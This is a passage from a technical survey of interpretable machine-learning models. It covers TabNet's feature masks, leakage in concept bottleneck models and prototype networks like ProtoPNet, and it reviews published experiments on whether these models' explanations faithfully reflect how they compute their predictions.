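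They also trained TabNet to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, which it did with 100% accuracy. They expected odor to score highly, because a model given only a mushroom's odor can exceed 98.5% accuracy. TabNet gave odor 43% of the importance, while three post-hoc methods gave it less than 30%. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, presumably about a different network. Odor's usefulness also doesn't show that a network relies on it. A network could classify the mushrooms correctly from other columns that vary with odor, and a low score for odor would then be faithful.

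Arık and Pfister compared four rankings of feature importance on census data, where the task is to predict income. All four put age first, but marital status ranked second by SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values, and ninth by TabNet. The other two methods ranked it eighth and tenth, so it is hard to say which ranking TabNet should have matched.

### Columns that influence the prediction through the mask

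Arık and Pfister wrote that a column with a mask value of zero should contribute nothing to the decision. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, showed that this can fail, because the choice of columns can itself carry information. In their smallest example, the label is the sum of two columns that are each 0 or 1, and the model shows its predictor at most one of them:

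| Record | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | column 1 is 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | column 2 is 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | column 2 is 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | nothing | 0 |

The predictor is always right, even though one of two independent columns is not enough to determine their sum. It succeeds because the selector used both columns to make its choice. TabNet can have the same problem because it computes its first mask from the full record.

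Oosterhuis and colleagues tested TabNet on all 1,024 possible records with ten binary columns. They built the label from five products of column pairs, and TabNet predicted it perfectly while selecting only two columns. Since two columns can't determine that label, the masks must have carried information about the others.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives an example of how setting unselected values to zero can mislead a reader. A café's profit depends on sales of hot chocolate on cold days and iced drinks on warm days, so temperature always matters. A model that learns to use few columns can set temperature to zero on every warm day. The predictor then uses the zero as a sign that the day is warm, but the explanation omits temperature. The example concerns models with separate networks for selection and prediction, but TabNet also replaces unselected values with zero.

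It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The ten-column test used the same records for training and testing, which makes such a code easy to learn. When Oosterhuis and colleagues used separate test data, TabNet selected the deciding column of Syn4 for 99.7% of records, so its masks were not hiding that column. TabNet more often erred by selecting irrelevant columns, which made up 29.5% of the columns it selected on Syn4 and 57.9% on Syn1, where only two columns matter.

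Each group proposes a remedy. Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected values with random draws from the same column, so that a zero no longer stands out. Oosterhuis and colleagues reveal columns gradually and base each choice only on values already revealed. They prove that this prevents the leak, but the method must make its first choice before seeing any values, so the odds are the same for every record. On Syn4, their method predicted slightly better than TabNet, with an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) of 0.810 against 0.789.

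### Masks that change between training runs

TabNet's masks can depend on the random weights from which training starts. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) built a ten-column table in which column 6 determines the label's odds for 45% of records, column 1 for 35% and column 2 for 20%. The correct ranking is 6, 1, 2. They trained TabNet ten times and ranked the columns each time.

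| Top three columns | Runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 2 (correct) | 4 | 99.78% to 99.95% |
| 1, 6, 2 | 2 | 99.88% to 99.90% |
| 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 99.63% |
| 6, 1, then an irrelevant column | 3 | 99.84% to 99.99% |

The most accurate run ranked an irrelevant column third, so a developer couldn't have used accuracy to find the bad rankings. A wrong ranking may still be faithful to its model, because two runs may have learned to use the columns differently. But someone who reads the masks to learn about the disease or the customers behind the data would draw different conclusions from different runs. Uçar and Hajiramezanali's method averages the parameters of ten mask networks and ranked the three columns correctly every time. The drawback is that its masks for single records are biased towards the columns that matter overall.

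Two later versions of TabNet are both called InterpreTabNet. One, described in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (Wa, Lu and Wang, 2023), is designed for stability. It adds layers to the part that computes the masks and replaces sparsemax with a related function whose sparsity a developer can adjust. Wa and colleagues also proposed a score called InterpreStability. They train several models, add up each model's masks over all steps and records without the weights η, and correlate every pair of results. A pair gets 1 point for a correlation above 0.9, 0.8 for one above 0.7, and so on down to 0.2 for one between 0 and 0.3. The score is the average of these points, unless all correlations exceed 0.9, in which case it is the average correlation.

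They compared nine models of each kind at three sizes of training set, using records of credit card clients in Taiwan:

| Training records | TabNet | InterpreTabNet (Wa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The new model was more stable at every dataset size, but only slightly at the largest. With the full dataset of 30,000 clients, it scored 0.977, between two tree ensembles at 0.972 and 0.993. On two small datasets, of 569 tumor biopsies and 1,797 handwritten digits, it scored 0.23 and 0.21. A set of models whose importance scores all correlate only weakly would score 0.2, so on small data a user should expect a retrained model to highlight different columns. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness, because models that always marked the same column, whatever they computed, would score 1.

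### Masks that spread over many columns

Sparsemax can set weights to zero, but it often leaves many columns with nonzero weights. *InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that TabNet's masks on the census data overlapped from step to step. Even with only two steps, the masks together covered every column.

InterpreTabNet draws each mask at random from a distribution that favors a single column, and training rewards differences between the distributions at different steps. The reward is a KL divergence multiplied by a factor r_M. A search tries values of r_M and keeps those that give readable masks, for example ones in which two or three columns each hold 20 to 25% of the importance. It then picks the most accurate of the resulting models.

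The new model was more accurate than TabNet on four of seven datasets and less accurate on three. The largest drop was on the mushroom data, from 99.94% to 96.62%, which is below what a model can reach from odor alone. Si and colleagues consider the objection that steps may repeat a column because the task needs few columns, and that making the steps use different columns could bring in useless ones. They respond that their model picked a few clear columns on the census data. The mushroom result suggests that the objection is partly right when one column nearly determines the label, though Si and colleagues don't test this.

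*InterpreTabNet* also showed figures from five models to 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning and asked which was best for finding the important features. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet and three chose TabNet. The students didn't know which model was which, but they couldn't check the figures against the models' computation, so the survey measures how plausible the figures seemed. InterpreTabNet also uses GPT-4 to describe the masks in words. *XNNTab* (2025) classes the result as post-hoc explanation. That label fits GPT-4's descriptions, which don't affect the prediction, better than it fits the masks.

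### Importance scores in newer tabular models

Recent research has turned to transformers for tables, particularly TabPFN, which takes labeled records as part of its input and predicts the labels of new ones. *TabOmics* (2026) describes a model of this kind for biological data with very many columns. The model can return an importance score for each column with its predictions, based on the attention from a record's label position to that column.

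The evidence for such scores resembles TabNet's original evidence. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) used synthetic tables with known relevant columns and found that attention identified them about as well as a random forest's importance scores did. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) gave TabPFN two informative columns among random ones. Attention was spread across the columns in the middle layers and concentrated on the two informative ones by the last layer, so an earlier layer's attention would identify them less clearly. Both tests show that attention can find useful columns, but neither changes the attention weights to check whether the prediction changes too.

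Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* with sTabNet, which is a separate design from TabNet despite its name. On synthetic data, accuracy fell sharply when they removed the columns with the highest attention weights. The result supports the ranking of columns across a whole dataset, but it doesn't show whether the weights are right for one record, which a loan applicant would want to know.

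## Concept scores in concept bottleneck models

TabNet can show which columns of a table it used because the columns already have names. Pixels have no such names, so a developer who wants readable quantities from an image classifier has to create them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties of the input, called concepts, such as "hooked bill" or "striped belly", and then predicts the label from them. It returns a score for each concept along with the label. A user who notices a wrong score can correct it and have the model predict the label again.

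### From input to concepts to label

The model has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and a head f turns the scores into a prediction ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder is usually a large neural network, while the head is often a single linear layer like the lender's classifier. Suppose a model predicts melanoma from photographs of skin, using two signs that dermatologists look for, streaks and dots. Its head computes 3 × streaks + 2 × dots − 3. For one photograph the encoder misses the streaks, and a dermatologist corrects the score:

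| | Streaks | Dots | Logit | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

These are soft scores, meaning probabilities between 0 and 1. A model with hard scores rounds each one to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. For the photograph, the head would then receive (0, 1) and output a probability of 0.27, which would not reflect the encoder's uncertainty about the streaks. Some models instead pass the head each concept's logit, which has no upper or lower limit.

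Training requires data in which people have marked each concept as present or absent. Koh and colleagues, who proposed the design under this name in 2020, described three ways to train it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write them as follows, where c stands for the true concepts, L_c for the error on the concepts and L_y for the error on the label:

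| Training | The encoder minimizes | The head minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) | L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g fixed |
| Joint | λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | the same sum |

In independent training, the head receives only true concepts, which are zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use finer differences between scores. In sequential training, it learns from the encoder's actual scores. In joint training, the label error also changes the encoder, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing in its training makes the "concept scores" match the concepts they are named after.

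### Correcting a score by hand

Changing a score by hand, as the dermatologist did, is called an intervention. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested how much interventions help. They drew cartoon robots of two invented types and chose the rule that linked a robot's body parts to its type. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model that used the seven body parts in the rule scored 84.5%, partly because its encoder couldn't detect whether a robot had knees. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised the model's accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting all of them raised it to 92.0%.

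The gain from correcting concepts depends on which ones the person gets right. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that averaged about 80% across concepts. The expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model only 11%. The difference arose because the language model was guessing about the knees, which needed correcting most often.

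In their other test, models had to decide whether a completed Sudoku board was valid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models could pass uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The concept bottleneck model handled 79.8% of boards without help, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. With blurrier images, the concept model's share fell to 58.8%. The model must get all 27 concepts right to recognize a valid board, so small error rates add up. If each concept had an independent 1% chance of error, the model would get at least one wrong on 24% of boards.

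In both tests, the concepts cover everything the label depends on. Most real tasks don't come with a list like that.

### How a score can carry more than its name

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. Its concepts include the tumor's grade, meaning how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that. Training rewards the model for encoding this missing information in its existing concept scores, which is called concept leakage.

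A small version of this example has two equally common treatments, A and B, and one concept, "high grade". In both groups of patients 90% of tumors are high grade, so the grade says nothing about the treatment. The encoder has picked up some trace of the cancer's spread and gives these scores:

| Right treatment | Tumors that are high grade | Score for "high grade" | Score reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
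| A | 90% | 0.6 | present |
| B | 90% | 0.9 | present |

A doctor would read both scores as "high grade" and be right for 90% of patients, but the head can output the correct treatment every time based on whether the score is above 0.75.

Parisini and colleagues measure this with the concepts-task leakage score. For concept i it is

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y) / H(y) − I(c_i; y) / H(y))

The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit for two equally likely classes. The mutual information I(ĉ; y) is how many bits of that uncertainty the score removes, and I(c; y) is how many the true concept removes. Here the score determines the treatment, so I(ĉ; y) = 1, while the true grade gives no information about it, so I(c; y) = 0. The leakage is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value. Rounding would turn both scores into 1, which would lower the leakage to 0 and the model's accuracy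 from 100% to 50%.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention produce a wrong prediction. Suppose the head's logit for treatment B is 20 × (score − 0.75), which is −3 for A patients and 3 for B patients. If a pathologist confirms that an A patient's tumor is high grade and sets the score to 1, the logit rises to 5 and the model wrongly switches to treatment B.

This can happen without joint training. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder only to detect a concept that was useless for predicting the label. Their data were four clusters of points, and the concept was whether a point lay above or below a line. But clusters with different labels lay at different distances from the line, and a soft score depends on that distance. A simple head predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from the soft scores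 and 49.5% from the hard ones.

Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be evidence about the label. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one class consisted of points whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept indicated the class. Hard scores reached only 51.9% accuracy there. To address this, they ran the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounded the scores each time, and averaged the resulting predictions. Accuracy rose to 95.2% on the ambiguous data and stayed at chance on the first dataset, as it should.

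A user can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it leaks. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When all the scores were replaced with the true concepts, the λ = 0.1 model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 points short. Raising λ generally reduced leakage but never removed it. When the true rule wasn't linear, using a linear head increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder then had to compute part of the rule.

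Concept embedding models, a popular variant, leave even more room for leakage. For each concept the encoder computes two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. The head receives the mixture

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The user sees p, but the head uses the whole vector, which can hold almost any information about the input. Parisini and colleagues point to an earlier result on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Concept embedding models trained with up to 90% of the attributes removed were about as accurate as models trained with all of them.

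### Other ways to measure leakage

CTL compares two amounts of information without checking that they are about the same thing. If a score loses 0.3 bits that the true concept has about the label and gains 0.3 bits from elsewhere, CTL is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

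I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is estimated by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the concepts and scores together. In the biopsy example, the measure gives 1 bit. On synthetic data, the estimate mostly fell as less leakage was built in, but it was occasionally negative, which is impossible for the true value.

Parisini and colleagues hold that independently trained models with hard scores can't leak, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues that found leakage in hard scores as well, though less of it. The claim that they can't leak seems slightly too strong, since an encoder's mistakes can depend on the class. If it wrongly reports "high grade" more often for B patients, even hard scores carry some information about the treatment.

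Skirzyński and colleagues used a check that needs no concept labels. They rounded each score to 0 or 1, which doesn't change whether the model judges a concept present or absent. On robots whose concepts were labeled automatically, rounding lowered accuracy about as much as substituting the true concepts did. With concepts labeled by CLIP, a model that matches images to text, correcting every concept lowered the standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Lockhart and colleagues' ambiguous data suggest some caution in interpreting the rounding results, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty.

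Automated concept labels are common because expert ones are expensive. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested models that learn concepts from automated labels and found that concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with other measures of concept quality, including leakage.

### CBM-Bench

The broadest comparison so far is *CBM-Bench*, which Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues released in November 2026. They used human concept labels to train six kinds of concept bottleneck model, three with hard scores and three with soft ones, each from three random starting points. All six used the same type of image network as the encoder, and the black box was the same network without concepts. The datasets were CUB and two collections of everyday images with labeled parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

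| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, all six models identified the concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy, so bad encoders can't explain why the hard models failed. The dataset has only 40 coarse parts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts. Alshami and colleagues also trained an oracle, a classifier that receives the true concepts, and it reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard models therefore did nearly as well as their concepts allow. The soft models beat the oracle by about 60 points, and the extra accuracy must come from information the true concepts don't contain. The measured CTL is consistent with this, since it was almost zero for hard models on every dataset and higher for soft ones.

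CBM-Bench also tested whether the encoder looks at the right part of the image. An attribution method marks the pixels that raised a concept's score, and the test computes

grounding = attribution inside the part's outline / all positive attribution

With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, the averages were 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. A model can therefore be 96% accurate on "red wing" while most of the evidence for it lies outside the wing. The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern, because another attribution method gave 53% to 68% on CUB and small parts are likely to score low regardless.

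The substitution test does not use attribution methods. It uses SUB, a set of synthetic bird images by Bader and colleagues in which one attribute replaces another that the species normally has. The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and detected that the old one was missing in 50% to 61%. Alshami and colleagues think the models memorize each species' list of attributes. CUB encourages this because its attributes describe the species, not the photograph. A bird with its belly hidden behind a branch still has the label "striped belly". A model that recognizes the species and outputs its usual attributes would therefore score very well on concept accuracy, even though it would derive the concept scores from the species instead of using them to predict it.

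### When the concepts don't determine the label

PartImageNet is an extreme case of an incomplete concept set. The best accuracy that any head can reach from the true concepts alone is

highest accuracy = Σ P(c) × max_y P(y | c)

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts. For each combination, the head can do no better than pick the most common class. In the biopsy example this gives 50%. If the scores contain nothing beyond the concepts, the model can't exceed this limit, and if it does exceed it, the scores must contain something else. A developer with an incomplete set can therefore have a model that is less accurate than a black box or one that leaks, unless someone finds and labels the missing concepts.

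When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the CUB attributes, the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts fell from 100% to 83.6%. Across five datasets and three levels of concept supervision, soft models leaked more when their concepts were incomplete in 14 of 15 comparisons. They advise developers to train a classifier on the true concepts first. They conclude that a task doesn't suit a concept-based approach if even a complex classifier does badly and no more concepts are available.

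The 100% on the full CUB set may explain why researchers took a while to notice the problem. Each species in CUB has its own list of attributes, so the concepts determine the label. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, and 72 of them used CUB.

Extra information doesn't always make up for a missing concept. In a second version of the robot test, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced "pointy or flat feet" with the six specific foot shapes that appeared in training, while 40% of the test robots had other shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the standard model was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of the rest. Three variants that pass extra image information to the head didn't beat the ordinary network either. The concept embedding model had encoded whether unfamiliar feet were pointy, but in a form the head hadn't been trained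 to use. A classifier trained on the model's vectors for those robots identified pointy feet with 99% accuracy, but one trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate.

### The case for removing the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows directly from how these models are trained. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

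They add that interventions therefore lack a sound basis. To set a concept to "present", someone has to choose a value for the internal score, but the score also depends on things other than the concept, so no single value is correct. For models that use logits, the usual workaround is to set "present" to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in the data and "absent" to the 5th.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty to the training. It pulls each internal score z towards a fixed target that depends only on the true concept, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

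penalty = γ × (z − target)²

All inputs with the concept then have nearly the same score, so the score can carry little information beyond the concept's presence. An intervention sets z to the target. A larger γ makes the constraint stricter.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts explain. The table compares a standard model with a minimal one at the highest γ.

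| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird photographs) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The method clearly works on simple images, where accuracy falls to about what the concepts alone allow. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the lost accuracy didn't come from the concepts. On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed hardly any of the leakage, and they concede that leakage is hard to remove completely on varied data.

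The measure can also miss leakage. With a low γ on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy was 100%, about 70 points above what the concepts seem to support. The scores must have encoded information about the label that the left-out attributes didn't capture.

Almudévar and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from interventions. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the standard model's errors, while minimal models with a low or medium γ improved more than any other design. These minimal models had a concept accuracy of about 96% on CUB, the same as a standard model. In CBM-Bench, however, the minimal model reached only 72% on CUB, against 95% or 96% for the others, so the method may be sensitive to how developers set it up.

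### The case for keeping it

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, responds to the same dilemma by defending leakage. The paper argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so banning leakage would make most concept models too inaccurate to use. When concepts are missing, a model without leakage gives the same partial explanation in terms of the listed concepts as a model with leakage, but gets more answers wrong.

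Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model's representation contains all the information about the label that the concepts miss, and keeps it separate from the part that an intervention changes. The biopsy model fails the second condition because its single score holds both the grade and the hint about the cancer's spread, so setting the score to 1 erases the hint.

To encourage benign leakage, the proposal adds a term to the training error. The model predicts the label a second time with all concepts set to their true values, and the new term is the error of that prediction:

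L_int = L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Training now rewards the head for predicting well after an intervention, which encourages it to read each concept from the place where interventions put it and to find the missing information elsewhere. The hypothesis that this separation will emerge is based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions first. In one supporting experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga added the term to an ordinary network with no concept training and treated some of its units as concepts during the simulated interventions. The network began to respond correctly to interventions, and those units predicted their concepts moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81.

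The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model added 500 unnamed activations to the 22 concept scores, which gave it a very wide channel for leakage.

| | Hybrid model with the new term | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Shared top-five weights per species | 4.31 of 5 | 4.45 of 5 |

The last row compares each model's five largest weights for a species with those of an independently trained model. The hybrid's weights overlapped with the independent model's almost as much as those of two independent models overlapped with each other. Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.01. The hybrid also benefited more from interventions. The leaky model was far more accurate and did at least as well on the measures that researchers normally use for these models.

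But comparing the largest weights leaves out most of the hybrid's unnamed part. Five hundred small contributions can outweigh five large ones, so the overlap doesn't show how much of a logit comes from the named concepts. The gap in accuracy implies that the hybrid was right where the independent model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. For those birds, the 22 scores users see are probably a poor guide to why the hybrid got the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models stop responding to interventions without the extra term, and doesn't rule out that a leaky model relies on accidental patterns that fail on new data. The robots with unfamiliar feet are a mild example of that failure.

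The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an additional variable to hold the task information that the concepts lack, so that the named scores can stay free of it. A hybrid model already has such a variable in its unnamed part. It still needs to output that part's share of the logit, as Madsen and colleagues require of language models with concept layers. With a linear head, this takes only a sum. A doctor could then see that the named concepts supply, for example, 0.4 of a logit of 3, and would know not to rely on them. Without that figure, Almudévar and colleagues have the better argument wherever people will act on the scores or correct them. Even with it, a model can come to depend so heavily on its unnamed part that it is in effect a black box, as Parisini and colleagues warn.

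### Concepts that a model discovers itself

Some recent designs avoid human concept labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any input. These features serve as the concepts, and the developer names them afterwards. Debole and colleagues describe one such model, Discover-then-Name, which uses CLIP to choose the names. The drawback is that nobody can specify the concepts in advance. In CBM-Bench, the image regions associated with a discovered concept were often dissimilar, though models whose autoencoders learn features at several levels of detail did better on average.

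*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) applied the idea to tables with XNNTab, a model that predicts from a weighted sum of autoencoder features. Each feature is named with a short rule that fits many of the rows that strongly activate it. XNNTab predicted income on census data with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for XGBoost and 81.5% for logistic regression.

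In the worked example, the model correctly predicts a high income for a 48-year-old. Three of the active features have rules that describe people aged 24 or younger, such as "age at most 24 and at most 31 working hours a week". Those rules cover only 61% to 67% of the people who strongly activate the features, and they don't cover this person. The three features' contributions are exact and all favor a low income, so someone who trusted the rules as names for the features would conclude that the model had treated the 48-year-old as young and counted that toward a low income.

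## Similarity scores in prototype networks

A prototype network labels an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Along with the label, it shows the user a patch of the new image next to a patch of a training image, with a score for how similar they are. Like XNNTab, these networks learn their own features, but they explain them with pictures instead of written rules. Most prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which researchers at Duke University introduced in 2018.

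### From patches to a logit

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet on VGG-16, a standard image network. Its layers turn a photograph into a grid, and each cell of the grid holds 512 numbers that represent one patch. The network also stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each bird species in CUB. A prototype is another list of 512 numbers, so the network can measure its distance from any patch. For a patch z and a prototype p,

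similarity = ln(1 + 1 / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ‖z − p‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. ProtoPNet computes the similarity for every patch and keeps the highest value as the prototype's score. The values for all patches, enlarged to the size of the photograph, give a heat map of where the match is. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the prototypes' scores.

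Suppose a small version has two species, two prototypes per species and lists of only two numbers. A photograph has three patches: a head at (1, 3), a wing at (4, 1) and a branch at (0, 0). Ignoring ε, the scores are:

| Prototype | Numbers | Closest patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow head | (1.2, 2.9) | head | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Sparrow wing | (4.5, 0.5) | wing | 0.50 | 1.10 |
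| Finch head | (1, 4) | head | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Finch wing | (4, 1.5) | wing | 0.25 | 1.61 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the logits are 3.04 + 1.10 = 4.14 for the sparrow and 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30 for the finch. The probability of a sparrow is 0.86. The wing score is higher for the finch, but the head score is higher for the sparrow by a larger margin.

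In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a Lincoln sparrow got a logit of 22.749 for the correct species and 14.891 for the Henslow sparrow. The first two prototypes shown, a wing and a head, contributed 3.938 and 3.101 to the winning logit, together less than a third of it. The losing species also had many good matches. A user who looks at only the best few matches therefore sees a small part of the comparison that decided the label.

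### Projection onto training patches

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its patch representations and prototypes together. One term in the training error pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the correct class, and another pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

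At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no corresponding image. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the representation of the closest training patch from the same class. If the first stage left the sparrow-head prototype at (1.3, 2.8) and the nearest sparrow patch is at (1.2, 2.9), the prototype moves there, and the program displays that patch from then on. An earlier design used a second network to draw its prototypes, but that network couldn't produce realistic birds. Projection avoids this problem by showing part of a real training image, but this can raise privacy concerns if the images are medical scans.

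The third stage retrains only the final layer's weights. This improves accuracy after projection and pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the model relies less on process of elimination, such as classifying a bird as a finch because it doesn't look like a sparrow.

### PIP-Net and ProtoViT

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes two later designs that compute the scores differently. One is PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses no distances and no projection. For each patch, a softmax divides a total of 1 among the prototypes, and a prototype's score is the largest share it gets from any patch. Classes can share prototypes, the final weights are never negative, and training encourages most of them to be zero. To illustrate a prototype, the program displays the training patches that score highest on it. PIP-Net also trains on pairs of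 altered versions of the same image and learns to represent matching patches alike, which is meant to stop it from grouping patches that look different to people.

ProtoViT (Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision transformer and keeps projection. Each prototype has up to four small pieces, which the model matches to separate pieces of the image. The prototype's score is the sum of the cosine similarities between its pieces and their matches. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is at most 1, so a prototype with four pieces can score up to 4.

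### The claim for case-based reasoning

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet's reasoning to that of ornithologists and physicians, who often justify an identification by pointing to a part and saying what it resembles. They contrasted ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods, writing that it has "a transparent reasoning process that is actually used to make predictions".

They also reported little loss of accuracy:

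| Task | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, full photographs | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| Birds, cropped photographs | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| Breast tumors, benign or malignant | 82.6% | 84.0% |

The VGG-16 figures come from other papers, so the small differences mean little. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since recent prototype networks exceed 90% accuracy on the same bird dataset.

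Part of the claim is true by construction, because the weighted scores sum exactly to the logit. Deleting the sparrow-head prototype from the example would lower the sparrow's logit from 4.14 to 1.10 and change the label to "finch". But users mostly look at the pictures, which explain a score only if the network matches patches for reasons a person can see in them.

### Similarity to the network and to a person

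In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) proposed a testable requirement, that ProtoPNet should score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three image networks and found cases where the model gave a high similarity score to patches that look different to people, and cases where it gave a low score to patches that look similar.

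In their first test, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise to parts of a photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to see. A prototype showing a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before. The network still named the right species. They repeated the test on 200 correctly classified photographs, counting a success if at least one of the five best-matching prototypes now matched a different part of the photograph. The success rate was 99.5% for one network and 93.0% for another. They don't find this very surprising, since crafted noise fools most neural networks, and ordinary photographs don't contain it.

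In the second test, which is closer to conditions in practice, the training images of half the species were compressed with JPEG at a quality that leaves barely visible traces. The table shows accuracy on test images with the same compression pattern and on the original test images.

| Image network | Same compression as in training | Original images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
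| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had evidently learned to recognize species partly by image compression. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave them the uncompressed version of a photograph, the similarity score of its best-matching prototype often dropped sharply. Yet the explanation for a compressed photograph showed one bird part next to a similar one, with no sign that compression mattered. Hospital scans from different machines could cause the same problem, and a doctor would be less likely to notice it than a birdwatcher.

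The scores in this test did drive the predictions. What misled was the picture, just as a concept score can have a misleading name.

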